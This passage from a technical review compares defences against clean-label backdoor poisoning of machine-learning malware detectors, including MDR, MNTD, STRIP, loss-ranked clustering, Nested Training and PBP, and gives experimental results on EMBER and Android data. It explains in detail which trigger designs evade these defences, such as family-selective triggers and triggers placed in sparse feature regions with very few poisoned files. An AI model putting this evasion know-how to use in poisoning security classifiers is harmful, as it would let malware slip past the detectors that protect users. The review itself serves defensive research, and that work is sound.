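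At these rates, the share of deleted files that are poisoned depends on how much of the training set is poisoned. Suppose a training set of 600,000 files contains 6,000 poisoned ones. At the reported limits, MDR would remove 5,940 of them and 594 clean files, so 91% of the deleted files would be poisoned. With only 600 poisoned files, it would remove 594 of them and 599 clean ones, so about half of the deleted files would be clean. The actual results were better than these limits, but a single rate for all conditions doesn't show by how much.

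Even in the second case, MDR would discard far fewer clean files than Isolation Forest did in 2020, when it deleted nearly 4% of the benign class to catch a rare-combination trigger. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different amounts of poison.

Wang and colleagues also compared MDR with other mitigations. They measured the share of poisoned samples removed and the retrained model's accuracy on ordinary test files and on triggered malware.

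One of the EMBER experiments used data with no poison. This check is important because some community will always produce the lowest malware scores, and almost any combination in it can score above the starting value of zero. Without a further threshold, MDR would report a trigger even in clean data. It might delete few files if that combination were rare, but a security team might spend days investigating an attack that never happened.

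One further set of experiments varied the surrogate model used to compute the SHAP values, and another varied the deployed model trained on the cleaned data. The team concluded that MDR does not rely on any specific model. The surrogate experiments are the stronger evidence for this because they test whether the trigger shows up in the SHAP values of more than one model. The choice of deployed model matters less once most of the poisoned files are gone, although some models may be more sensitive than others to the few that remain.

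A more serious limitation is that both attacks came from one study, which used SHAP to choose influential features for its triggers. MDR also uses SHAP, to search for influential features that push towards "benign". The high removal rates are good evidence that MDR can find triggers chosen with SHAP, but much weaker evidence that it can find triggers chosen by some other measure.

### Replications and related methods

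No independent team appears to have published a replication of MDR or tested it against a newer attack. Tian and colleagues tested eight existing defences in 2023 and Utomo and colleagues tested three in 2026, but neither group included MDR. Tian, Kong and colleagues cite MDR in their 2025 paper as an example of filtering with SHAP values, but their own method compresses sparse feature values instead.

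Repeating the main experiments should be fairly easy. The repository for *Make Data Reliable* includes the poisoned feature data, so nobody has to recreate the attacks. It also lists commands for the EMBER comparison and the tests with other models, but no separate command for the PDF comparison. Running the same code on the same data would mainly check that the published figures are correct. Applying MDR, with its settings unchanged, to attacks from outside the paper would be more informative. The eight kinds of trigger values in the 2026 study would be a good start, especially the four that Isolation Forest mostly missed.

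Researchers also seem not to have published a second SHAP-based filter for poisoned malware data from 2023 to 2026. They have used SHAP to find recording errors and wrong labels in malware datasets, but people had to interpret the explanations. *XGBD* uses explanations to guide backdoor detection in graph data, where each sample is a network of linked items. It builds on a strategy for images and text that picks out samples on which the model's loss, a measure of its error, falls unusually fast during training. That signal may be weaker for clean-label malware poison, because a model can also quickly learn to classify ordinary benign files correctly.

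Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) argue in *PBP* that defences that filter training data usually work against only a few attack methods, and that they require control over training. The second limitation clearly applies to MDR, since a company that buys a trained model has no training set to clean. The first may apply too, but MDR has been tested against only two strategies from a single study, which is not enough to tell.

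### What MDR assumes about the trigger

MDR's first assumption is that the trigger pushes files strongly towards "benign". This must hold for the surrogate trained on the poisoned data, but it need not hold for a clean model. MDR can therefore find triggers that would have no effect on a clean model's predictions, or would even push them towards "malicious", as rare combinations often did in clean neural networks.

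MDR works only if the surrogate learns the backdoor. If the surrogate learns the trigger only weakly, the trigger's SHAP values will be small and the test on malware will show little change, even if the deployed model has learned the backdoor well. A cautious defender would run MDR with several surrogates, including one of the same type as the deployed model, and compare the resulting triggers.

MDR also assumes that many samples share the same trigger values. If only a few do, Louvain may fail to isolate them because modularity has a known resolution limit. In a large graph, the division with the highest modularity can merge a small, distinct group into a larger one. The final score also becomes less reliable. If 600 poisoned files carry the trigger and two files outside the community match it, the score is 300. With 30 poisoned files it is 15, and with three it is 1.5. Backdoors with very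 few poisoned files are therefore difficult for MDR, even if their triggers have a strong effect.

Finally, the trigger has to work on malware in general, because MDR chooses the suspect community by its effect on a collection of malware samples. Suppose a selective backdoor protects one malware family that makes up 1% of the collection. If the trigger lowers that family's scores from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls by only 0.008. A harmless community whose values lower every score by 0.05 would have more than six times the effect on the average, so it would look more suspicious. Averaging the scores separately for each family would make the selective backdoor much easier to detect, provided the defender has samples of the protected family and knows which ones they are.

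## Which stealthy backdoors fall outside the defence's assumptions?

MDR looks for a trigger that many files share, that pushes their classification strongly towards "benign" and that hides malware of any kind. Researchers have published two clean-label backdoors that only partly meet these conditions. One works mainly on a single malware family, and the other needs so few poisoned files that a filter may have hardly any pattern to find. Both teams tested several defences, but neither lists MDR among them.

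### A backdoor for one malware family

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a backdoor that protects only one chosen malware family, because a malware author has little reason to hide other people's malware. The trigger takes effect only in combination with features that members of that family already share. The model should still classify other malware with the same trigger as malicious.

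The team used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, including 14,775 malware apps from 400 families. They trained a neural network on 10,000 yes/no features and poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 benign apps. Across ten families, the attack success rate was 74% to 98% on the chosen family and 9% to 66% on all other malware. The classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 on ordinary apps, compared with 0.926 for a clean model.

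The backdoor still worked when the training set included older samples of the family, correctly labelled as malicious. Yang and colleagues added about two thirds of the samples from each of three families, and the attack succeeded at least 88% of the time. It also worked on new variants from 2017 to 2020, with success rates from 48% to 89% across eight families, although the poisoning had used only the older data.

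The backdoor was less reliably selective than the headline figures suggest. Of the 13 largest families, which account for 80% of the malware, Yang and colleagues judged that eight did well with the default settings. When they put the triggers into working apps, the backdoor was no longer selective for four of the ten original families, and 88% to 99% of other malware carrying the trigger also passed as benign. In the main experiment too, families that closely resembled other malware were harder to single out.

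### Testing the model with MNTD

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) examines the finished model rather than the training files. The defender trains thousands of "shadow" models, half of them clean and half with backdoors that use random triggers. The defender then gives every shadow model the same inputs and trains a meta-classifier to recognise backdoored models from their outputs. To test a suspect model, the defender feeds it those inputs and passes its outputs to the meta-classifier. An optional step called query tuning adjusts the inputs during training to make clean and backdoored models easier to tell apart.

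Yang's team trained 2,304 shadow models of each kind and used 100 inputs. They report AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives averages, with a range where the team tested three families.

| Backdoor | Data | AUC without query tuning | AUC with query tuning |
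|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 explanation-guided attack | EMBER | 0.800 | 0.919 |
| 2020 explanation-guided attack | Android | 0.459 | 0.862 |
| Ordinary backdoor using strongly benign features | Android | 0.836 | 0.960 |
| Selective, feature values only | Android | 0.508–0.557 | 0.518–0.545 |
| Selective, working apps | Android | 0.524–0.566 | 0.514–0.524 |
| Selective, attacker with less data and a different model | Android | 0.438–0.511 | 0.457–0.660 |

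The EMBER result is encouraging for defenders because the 2020 attack in that test used a natural-combination trigger, a kind that Isolation Forest mostly misses. But MNTD had an advantage, because its shadow models used random triggers drawn from the 35 features the team considered modifiable, and the real trigger used 17 of those.

MNTD did little better than guessing on the selective backdoor. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to selectivity, since a backdoor for one family changes the model less than a backdoor for all malware. But their comparison with the 2020 attack, which MNTD did detect, doesn't isolate that cause. At the selective attack's poison rate of 0.1%, with a trigger of 30 features, the 2020 attack succeeded only 34% of the time on Android. To make it work well, the team raised the poison rate to 4% and the trigger size to 80 features. The models in which MNTD detected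 the 2020 attack therefore had about 40 times as much poison in their training data as those with the selective backdoor.

Other evidence suggests that selectivity was only part of the reason MNTD failed. The selective backdoor for one family, Cussul, also worked on 66% of other malware, and MNTD still missed it. In a later test by Tian and colleagues, MNTD failed on an Android backdoor that was meant to work on all malware but used only 100 poisoned apps. The small amount of poison and the large number of possible trigger features may matter as much as the choice of a single family. Yang's team also gave MNTD the exact list of 2,171 features the attacker could use, but this didn't help much, and its AUC with query tuning was between 0.476 and 0.515.

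For working apps and an attacker with less data and a different model, the AUC without query tuning fell to between 0.002 and 0.117, which means the meta-classifier consistently rated backdoored models as less suspicious than clean ones. This difference ran in the opposite direction from the one in the shadow models. A defender with one suspect model wouldn't know when to reverse the score.

### STRIP and two other general defences

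STRIP checks individual files after the model is in use. The defender blends a suspect file's features with those of many clean files and runs the model on each blend. If the file carries an ordinary trigger, the trigger should survive the blending and keep every prediction at "benign". Without a trigger, the predictions should vary more. STRIP measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy,

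$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of malware. The entropy is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.08 when $p$ is 0.01. Files with unusually low average entropy are suspects.

To test STRIP, Yang and colleagues blended each file with 100 clean ones. Its AUC was 0.801 on the ordinary backdoor and between 0.396 and 0.486 on the selective one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 15% of clean files, STRIP missed 34% of files with the ordinary trigger and 88% to 90% of those with the selective one. With the threshold set for 3% false alarms, it missed 97% of files even with the ordinary trigger. No antivirus vendor could accept either threshold, so STRIP was a weak defence here even against the ordinary backdoor. Yang and colleagues suggest that blending two sparse lists of yes/no features creates unrealistic apps, which makes the model less certain about its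 predictions, with or without a trigger.

The STRIP figures are also an imperfect measure of protection. They come from 2,000 triggered samples drawn from both malware and benign apps, but the three chosen families have only 48 to 210 apps each, so at most about a tenth of the samples could have been malware that the backdoor was designed to hide. The trigger was supposed to have no effect on most of the others, so STRIP had little to detect in them.

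Activation Clustering divides each class's training files into two groups by their activations in the neural network's last hidden layer, and treats a small or clearly separate group as likely poison. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the recommended size threshold flagged the malware class every time, although that class contained no poison. For two of the three families, it also flagged the benign class of a clean model. Malware families are diverse enough to form groups of their own, and 100 poisoned apps are far too few to explain a group containing 30% of the benign class.

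Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest set of feature changes that makes a model assign nearly every file to a given class. An unusually small set suggests a backdoor. For the benign class, it found sets of 21 features in the clean models and 20 to 28 in the backdoored ones, so set size did not distinguish them. The search could find such sets in clean models because they too have combinations of features that make malware look benign.

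### Backdoors that need very few files

A model learns to classify files in a region of the feature space from the training files that fall there. Tian and colleagues point out that many regions of the malware feature space are almost empty. Some EMBER features have more than 100,000 values, most of which appear in very few files, and most Android features are absent from nearly every app.

The same number of poisoned files affects a rare feature value much more than a common one. Suppose a value occurs in three of 600,000 training files, all three of them malicious. If 30 poisoned benign files also have it, 91% of the files with that value are benign, and the model can associate the value with benign software while misclassifying only three of those files. If the value instead occurs in 60,000 files, half of them malicious, the same 30 poisoned files raise the benign share from 50% to 50.02%.

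Tian and colleagues conclude that low density matters far more to a backdoor's success than whether its features already lean towards "benign". A backdoor is hard to plant in a region with many training files, even if the region leans towards "benign", because the model also has to fit those files. In their tests with neural networks, 30 poisoned files in EMBER, or 0.01% of the benign class, reduced detection of triggered malware to 0.018%. On a set of about 220,000 Android training apps, 100 poisoned apps reduced it to 0.045%. In one EMBER experiment, a single poisoned file reduced it to 0%.

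They also found that the choice of poisoned files mattered more than their number, and that adding many typical benign files weakened the backdoor. The model already classifies such files as benign, so training on them does little to teach it the trigger. This may explain why a higher poison rate sometimes weakened the 2020 attack on EmberNN.

Low-density triggers had no clear advantage over explanation-guided ones on a random forest for PDF files. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the if-else rules that tree models build. The most extreme results come from neural networks, so they don't show that one file would be enough to backdoor a LightGBM model.

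Manual auditing is much harder when so few files are poisoned. If 30 of 300,000 benign-labelled files are poisoned, an analyst who examines SHAP values for 100 randomly chosen files has about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. The analyst would have to examine about 22,000 files for a 90% chance.

### Eight defences against sparse triggers

Tian and colleagues tried eight defences on these backdoors, including MNTD, Activation Clustering and Neural Cleanse. Isolation Forest, run with default settings, removed 6,839 clean EMBER files and none of the 30 poisoned ones. Activation Clustering removed two poisoned files and 39,343 clean ones.

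Four other methods change the training, the model or its input. An autoencoder replaces each input with a reconstruction that may lose the trigger. DP-SGD adds noise during training and limits how much any one training file can change the model. Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons that are highly sensitive to small changes in their weights. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs altered to fool it.

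MNTD had an AUC of 0.837 on EMBER and 0.526 on Android, according to the paper's results table, though its text calls these figures accuracies (83.65% and 52.58%). The shadow models' triggers again came from 35 modifiable features on EMBER, but from more than 900 on Android. Training the shadow models on the features most typical of benign apps didn't help on Android, because none of the real trigger's features were among the top 100, even after poisoning.

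Since sparse regions were the weakness, the team tried to remove them. Their method, subspace compression, first moves extreme values of each EMBER feature to a cut-off based on the middle half of the data. It then divides features that still have a huge number of values into 100 equal ranges. Finally, it merges any range that holds too few files with the neighbouring range that has the more similar mix of malicious and benign files. Android features are yes/no, so the team could only drop the rare ones. Removing those present in under 1% of the training apps left 968 features.

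The table shows the share of triggered malware that the model caught, with accuracy on ordinary files in brackets. The compressed sets contained more poison because small amounts no longer created an effective backdoor in EMBER.

| Defence | EMBER, 30 poisoned | EMBER compressed, 2,000 poisoned | Android, 100 poisoned | Android compressed, 300 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% (99.3%) | 41.5% (99.2%) | 0.05% (98.3%) | 4.3% (98.2%) |
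| Isolation Forest | 0.02% (99.3%) | 95.5% (88.1%) | 0.05% (98.3%) | 14.3% (97.7%) |
| Activation Clustering | 0.01% (98.9%) | 53.6% (99.1%) | 0.04% (98.3%) | 0.04% (98.3%) |
| Autoencoder | 2.2% (98.0%) | 90.1% (97.7%) | 44.6% (96.7%) | 75.6% (97.2%) |
| DP-SGD, middle noise setting | 96.3% (86.0%) | 98.6% (81.7%) | 94.3% (91.8%) | 92.6% (91.7%) |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0.02% (99.1%) | 56.6% (98.9%) | 0.8% (97.9%) | 2.6% (96.7%) |
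| Adversarial training | 0.01% (98.7%) | – | 0.05% (97.9%) | – |
| Neural Cleanse | Trigger not found | 97.4% (98.7%) | Trigger not found | 96.7% (98.0%) |

On the original features, only DP-SGD stopped both backdoors, but it made the EMBER model misclassify one in seven ordinary files. The autoencoder helped on Android, but the share of malware caught ranged from 29% to 92%, depending on the trigger.

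Compression worked better on EMBER than on Android. Compression alone lowered accuracy on EMBER by only about 0.1 percentage points, even though the simulated attacker knew about the defence and had access to compressed data. The false-positive rate was 0.74%, close to the 0.67% that Severi's team measured on their own clean network but over seven times the 0.1% limit that many products need. On Android, the false-positive rate was 2.45%, and 300 poisoned apps still defeated the compressed model almost completely.

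Neural Cleanse improved the most. On the original EMBER features, it had proposed a trigger of 37 features, none of them correct. After compression, it found six of the 16 real features and three wrong ones, which was enough to repair the model. The team retrained the model on 60,000 clean files, after adding the recovered features to 6,000 malware samples among them. Retraining on clean files without adding those features didn't remove the backdoor. A partly correct trigger can therefore be enough to repair a model, which is encouraging for MDR because its search may recover only part of a trigger.

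Isolation Forest's 95.5% overstates how well it worked, because it removed 206,043 clean files along with 1,862 of the 2,000 poisoned ones, and accuracy fell to 88%.

### How the two backdoors compare with MDR's assumptions

Wang and colleagues built three assumptions about the trigger into MDR, and the two backdoors depart from them in different places.

| MDR's assumption | Selective backdoor | Sparse-region backdoor |
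|---|---|---|
| The trigger pushes files strongly towards "benign" | Mainly in the chosen family | Probably, once the model has learned it |
| Many poisoned files share the trigger | About 100 in the Android tests | 30 in EMBER and 100 on Android, sometimes fewer |
| The trigger hides malware in general | 9% to 66% of other malware | Nearly all malware |

A selective backdoor could cause problems as early as the step where MDR computes SHAP values. In a new version of the three-feature model, the trigger is a single feature, t, and P is a feature of the protected family. The model outputs 0.9 if A is present, unless t and P are both present too. Otherwise it outputs 0.1. A poisoned benign file has t but neither A nor P.

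If the background is typical malware, with A but without P or t, revealing t never changes the output, so its SHAP value is zero. If the background is malware from the protected family, with A and P, t lowers the output by 0.8 in the two of six orders where it comes first, so its SHAP value is −0.267. If the family makes up 1% of a mixed malware background, the value shrinks to about −0.003. MDR's list of features that push strongly towards "benign" would then leave out t, so MDR would not distinguish the poisoned files from others.

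Real selective backdoors are less selective than this, which helps the defender. A trigger that also hides 66% of other malware should have visible SHAP values against an ordinary background and should lower malware scores in MDR's later test. The four families that lost selectivity in working apps would look much like ordinary backdoors in that test. In a brief check on Windows files, Yang and colleagues found weaker selectivity than on Android. With the default settings, between 31% and 97% of other malware also passed as benign. MDR might therefore work better against selective backdoors on Windows, the only one of the two platforms its developers tested it on.

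Sparse-region backdoors use triggers that hide nearly all malware, so MDR's test on malware should easily detect them if the poisoned files end up in a community of their own. But when only 30 files among hundreds of thousands are poisoned, the Louvain algorithm may merge them into a larger group. If only one file is poisoned, the similarity step cannot find it, because there is no other poisoned file that shares its feature values. On Android, MDR's first step could also discard the trigger, because a feature present in only 100 of 220,000 apps has almost no variance.

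The finding that benign orientation matters little is less of a problem for MDR, because MDR only needs the trigger to influence the surrogate trained on the poisoned data. MDR also lists features file by file, so a trigger feature can rank low across the whole dataset and still appear on the poisoned files' lists. But nobody has measured how often a surrogate would learn the trigger from so few files.

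The likely failures of MDR are thus inferences from its design and these experiments. Yang and colleagues propose two changes that might help, though they haven't tested either. One is to scan for a selective backdoor one malware family at a time, but they warn that the defender has to guess the protected group correctly. The other is to remove features that mainly identify families, which would make malware more uniform and selective triggers harder to create. Given the example above, it might also help to draw the SHAP background from one family at a time.

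Compression might help MDR with sparse triggers by forcing the attacker to use thousands of poisoned files, which would be easier to group. But compression would also make more clean files share the same merged values, so MDR might delete more clean files. Testing the combination on Tian's EMBER data would show which effect is larger.

### Two attacks from September 2026

Newer attack studies haven't filled the gap. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a clean-label backdoor on two neural networks that read a Windows program's raw bytes. The attack's benign files look like malware to the detector, with an average score of about 0.85, but antivirus engines seldom flag them. In the models used for the defence tests, with 1% of the training files poisoned, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on one network and 22% on the other.

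None of the three defences tested uses attributions. STRIP missed every triggered file when the team allowed 5% false alarms. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean files rarely activate and then retrains the model, lowered both success rates by only about seven percentage points. Anti-Backdoor Learning is designed to isolate files that the model learns unusually easily. It found none of the 320 poisoned files for one network and eight for the other, and accuracy on clean files fell to 56% and 50%.

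Attributions might do better here, since the three-feature model suggests that a trigger stands out most in benign files that resemble malware. MDR would still need changes to work on raw bytes, because it matches features by name and value, and these networks' features are positions in an input of about a million bytes.

The other paper, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studies attacks that mislead antivirus engines into supplying wrong labels, so it falls outside the clean-label setting. The attacker aims to make a detector misjudge particular files without altering them, so there is no trigger for MDR to recover. With 13 engines, the attacks succeeded on 92% of the targets on average across eight detectors. Six defences, none based on attributions, lowered this to between 82% and 87%.

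*Weaponizing Ground Truth* recommends limiting how many similar files enter the training set, or how much weight they carry, because these attacks rely on many near-copies of the same file. It also advises vendors to record where each file came from and to recheck files whose labels differ between engines or change abruptly.

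## Do defences without SHAP do better?

MDR uses SHAP values to decide which files resemble one another. Other defences use a decision tree, random noise or the activations of a neural network instead, and several have lowered attack success on Windows or Android data by 80 percentage points or more. Nobody seems to have compared them with MDR on the same data. These other defences don't identify the trigger, and at least two of them appear to raise false positives by more than a security vendor could easily accept.

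### Leaving the suspicious clusters until last

In 2024, Severi and colleagues still inspected only influential features but changed how the defender picks out suspicious files. Their method needs no trusted reference data and cleans the training set before the defender trains the final model, so it isn't tied to one type of model.

The defender first trains a decision tree and uses entropy to rank the features by how well each one separates the two classes. On EMBER, the defender keeps the top 16. The OPTICS algorithm then clusters the benign-labelled files by density on those features, much as HDBSCAN does. The method assumes that the largest cluster is clean, which is reasonable because poisoned files are a small part of the benign class.

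Next, the defender trains a model on the largest cluster and all the malicious files, then measures its loss on every other cluster. If the model gives a benign file a malware probability of $p$, the standard loss for that file is $-\ln(1-p)$, which is about 0.05 when $p$ is 5% and 2.3 when $p$ is 90%. The defender adds the clusters with the lowest average loss to the clean set, retrains the model, and scores the remaining clusters again. In a later conference version of the paper, Severi and colleagues add 5% of the clusters at a time, so it takes about 16 rounds to accept 80% of them.

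The order matters because a model trained on the poisoned files learns to classify them as benign and gives them a low loss. If those files stay out of the training set, the model doesn't learn the trigger, and their loss can stay high. One version of the defence adds a fixed share of clusters to the clean set and discards the rest. Another uses changes in the loss to decide which clusters to discard.

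Severi and colleagues tested the loss-change version on a 10% sample of EMBER with a poison rate of 4%. Attack success fell from 98.67% to 7.03% for rare-combination triggers and from 49.04% to 1.45% for natural-combination triggers. The second result is more notable because Isolation Forest misses nearly all the poison with natural-combination triggers.

The filtered models had false-positive rates of about 2.0% to 2.4%, at least 20 times the 0.1% limit that many products need. The paper doesn't tabulate the rate for an undefended model, so the filter's effect on this rate has to be estimated. The nearest comparison is with models trained using a variant of the defence that alters suspicious files instead of deleting them. Those models had rates of 1.64% to 1.84%. The LightGBM model in the 2020 study, trained on all of EMBER, had a rate of 1.12%. Filtering therefore probably added a few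 tenths of a percentage point, and the small training sample may explain much of the remaining gap with the 2020 model.

The result for natural combinations needs explaining, because in the 2020 study a clean neural network was almost as accurate on benign files carrying such a trigger as on other benign files, which suggests their loss should be low. But the first model in the 2024 method is trained on only one cluster of benign software, so it may have a high loss on any group that differs from that cluster. The filter could then discard legitimate files along with the poisoned ones that share their values. The final model would be less likely to treat those values as benign, which would lower attack success and raise false positives even if the data contained no poison.

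### Altering files instead of deleting them

In the variant called patching, the defender keeps the suspicious files but overwrites each one's most important features with values from the clean clusters. This should break up the trigger while still letting the model learn from unusual but legitimate programs.

On EMBER, patching often failed and sometimes raised attack success, probably because it overwrites only the top-ranked features. If some of the trigger's values are outside that group, the patched files still share them and still have benign labels. The model may even depend more on those values, because patching has removed other features that marked the files as benign.

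Patching did better on network traffic, where Severi and colleagues tried to detect computers infected with the Neris botnet. They reduced about 1,100 features to four and compared filtering with patching on a gradient-boosting model, using a fixed cut-off of 80% of the clusters. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 51% to 88% of the time, depending on the poison rate. Filtering reduced this to 0% to 6.45%, and patching to 0% to 10.95%.

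The paper describes patching as generally better for the F1 score. Patching's average was slightly higher than filtering's, at 93% against 92%, but filtering scored higher at three of the five poison rates. Patching had the lower false-positive rate at four of the five.

The traffic experiments also show that a model-agnostic filter can work much better for one model than another. With a fixed cut-off, the gradient-boosting model had F1 scores of 86% to 97% and false-positive rates of 0.02% to 0.21%. The neural network's F1 scores were only 46% to 65%, and between 11% and 32% of the poison was still in its training data. Filtering by loss changes did worse than the fixed cut-off on this task. A defender with a new kind of data would not know in advance which version to use.

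Half of these attacks used SHAP to choose the trigger's features, and half used entropy. The defence always used entropy, and the published averages combine its results against both kinds of attack. This is fairly good evidence that a defender can find the influential features without SHAP, even when the attacker has used it. However, the averages could hide a difference between the two kinds of attack.

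Older defences did poorly on the same traffic data. When the team poisoned 5% of the data and used spectral signatures to remove 1,000 samples from a neural network's training set, an average of 54 of those removed were poisoned. Random removal would have caught about 50. Activation Clustering never identified the poison. Both methods were developed for image networks, and the team suspects that small, fully connected networks don't form the internal representations they rely on.

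Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how their defence works might be able to adapt to it.

### Noise, ensembles and fewer features

Nested Training detects poisoned samples by their sensitivity to noise. Ho and colleagues found that randomly changing features affects a backdoored model's accuracy more on poisoned samples than on clean ones. Presumably this is because the backdoor depends on a particular combination of feature values, and changing one or two can break it. Their method combines the outputs of several models, called an ensemble, to find and remove most of the poisoned samples.

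This is nearly the opposite of the idea behind STRIP, a defence from image research that relies on a trigger still controlling the model's prediction after the defender blends the input with others. In lists of file features, changing one value can be enough to break a trigger's combination of values, so sensitivity to changes may be a more natural sign of a trigger.

On EMBER, Nested Training raised the detection of triggered malware from 3.42% to 93.2% across two model architectures. But it also raised detection from 3.57% to 93.2% when there was no poisoning, which removing poison cannot explain. The method must also have changed how the models treat the trigger's values in legitimate software, perhaps by deleting ordinary benign files that contain them.

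This benefits a company that wants to stop malware, because it doesn't matter to a customer whether a missed file exploited a backdoor or an existing weakness. But the 93.2% is weaker evidence that the method finds poison than it first appears. A count of the clean files removed in the unpoisoned case would show the downside of the extra detection.

*Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning-based Malware Detection Models and Countermeasures* (2022) tests a simpler defence, dimensionality reduction, which replaces the features with a smaller number of new ones. A trigger that depends on exact values of particular features may become less distinct when those features are merged or dropped. A year later, Tian and colleagues tried subspace compression, which has a similar aim but merges the values within each feature.

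The attack in that study needed no knowledge of the model and succeeded up to 80.50% of the time at a poison rate of 14%. Dimensionality reduction lowered the success rate "by 76.00%", which would leave about 4.5% of attacks succeeding if the figure is in percentage points, or about 19% if it is relative. The poison rate also makes the result hard to apply elsewhere, since 14% of a training set the size of EMBER's would be 84,000 files.

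### Repairing a network that someone else trained

All the defences above need the training data. PBP (post-training backdoor purification) is meant for companies that have only the finished model. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the defender has the neural network and a small set of clean files but knows nothing about the trigger.

PBP first tries to find the parts of the network that carry the backdoor. It uses the network's batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them and store the average and variance of those signals from training. These statistics contain a trace of the backdoor because poisoned files contributed to them.

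The defender trains a new network from scratch on the clean files with the objective

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong classifications. The second, scaled by $\alpha$, penalises differences between the two networks in the average and variance of the signals at each layer. Together they train the new network to classify files while imitating the internal behaviour of the suspect one. PBP records which weights receive the largest updates during this training and treats the corresponding weights in the suspect network as likely to carry the backdoor. It then discards the new network.

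In the second phase, the defender adds random noise to the suspect network's weights and trains it further on the clean files. Ordinary training of this sort, called fine-tuning, tends to bring the backdoor back. PBP therefore reverses the direction of the updates for the suspected weights on every other pass:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,m\odot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the vector of weights after step $t$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $m$ is −1 for suspected weights and 1 for the others. The passes in between use normal updates, because reversing them every time would damage the network's ordinary performance.

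Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on two attacks. On EMBER, they used the 2020 attack with a natural-combination trigger. On Android apps from the AndroZoo collection, they used the selective backdoor to protect the Kuguo malware family. The clean set was 10% the size of the training data. The table compares PBP with the best result from five other fine-tuning methods.

| Data | Poison rate | Attack success before | Best other method | PBP | Accuracy before | Accuracy after PBP |
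|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| | 1% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 15.4% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| | 5% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 17.6% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| AndroZoo | 0.5% | 82.9% | 70.4% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| | 1% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 13.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| | 2% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| | 5% | 99.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

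The paper's abstract describes a reduction from 100% to almost 0%. That fits some of the Android results but not the EMBER results, where about one in six triggered files still passed as benign. The PBP figures for EMBER at 0.5% and 2% are identical to two decimal places in both columns, which may be a copying error.

The Android results are valuable because they cover the selective backdoor, which MNTD could barely detect and MDR would probably handle poorly. They are also easier to interpret, because a clean Android model missed almost none of the triggered malware. When PBP lowered attack success to a few percent, it was therefore undoing the effect of poisoning. However, the lowest poison rate was 0.5%, five times the 0.1% that Yang and colleagues used when they introduced the attack. The other fine-tuning methods worked only at the higher rates, which suggests that small amounts of poison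 are harder to remove, and 0.1% could be harder still.

On EMBER, the trigger got malware past even a clean model up to 90% of the time, so perfectly removing the backdoor would have left the rate far above PBP's 15% to 18%. As with Nested Training, the defence must have made the model more likely to flag files with the trigger's values, including those that would have passed without poisoning.

That strictness lowers accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to benign files that the repaired model classifies as malware. Half of EMBER's test files are benign, so if all the new errors are of this kind, a 2.5-point fall in accuracy means a rise of about five points in the false-positive rate. On a computer with 100,000 harmless files, that would be about 5,000 more false alarms. On Android, another 20 rounds of normal training recovered part of the loss, bringing accuracy to between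 97.5% and 98.2%, with attack success between 0.03% and 8.25%. The remaining loss of accuracy would still matter in a product.

### Requirements and costs

| Defence | What it changes | Trusted data | Extra models to train | Type of classifier | Reported cost | Identifies the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDR | Training set | Known malware | A surrogate | Any | Under 0.1% of clean samples removed | Yes |
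| Loss-ranked clusters (2024) | Training set | None | One per round | Any | False positives of 2.0% to 2.4% on EMBER | No, but isolates groups of files |
| Nested Training | Training set | – | An ensemble | Two architectures tested | – | No |
| Dimensionality reduction | Features | – | None | – | – | No |
| PBP | Trained model | Clean files, benign and malicious | One auxiliary network | Neural networks with batch normalization | 2.4 to 2.6 points of accuracy on EMBER | No, marks weights |

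The first four defences require retraining the final model on cleaned or reduced data. For a vendor that already retrains regularly, the main added work would be training the extra models. This is practical for decision trees and small neural networks, as Severi and colleagues argue for their own method, but the computation required grows with the number of rounds and the size of the training set. They describe Nested Training as computationally demanding.

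PBP avoids full retraining but depends on clean files, which are harder to obtain than the paper suggests. On Android, 983 apps (1% of the training data) were enough, but the main EMBER results used 10%, or about 60,000 files. Nguyen and colleagues suggest collecting files from public repositories, reusing training data where it is available, and having third parties check the labels. But label checks cannot catch clean-label poison, which both the repositories and the old training data could contain.

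A repair can also fail if there is too little clean data. When Severi and colleagues tried another repair method, Selective Amnesia, on their botnet detector, a 1% clean set didn't stop the attack. A 5% set reduced attack success from 65% to 30%, and even a 10% set didn't eliminate the backdoor.

MDR has the advantage of returning a list of feature values. A security team can search later uploads for those values, look for malware that already carries them, and check other models for the same weakness. The 2024 clustering method provides less useful information, though an analyst could examine a discarded cluster for values that its files share. PBP identifies weights inside a network, from which an analyst can learn very little about the files that caused the problem.

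A company could also combine defences, filtering its training data by loss, running MDR on the discarded clusters to look for a common trigger, and using a repair method on models it bought elsewhere. Severi and colleagues recommend combining their filter with defences that act during and after training, but leave the design to future work. The false positives from each step might add up, so a combination would need its own test.

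### Why the published figures don't make a ranking

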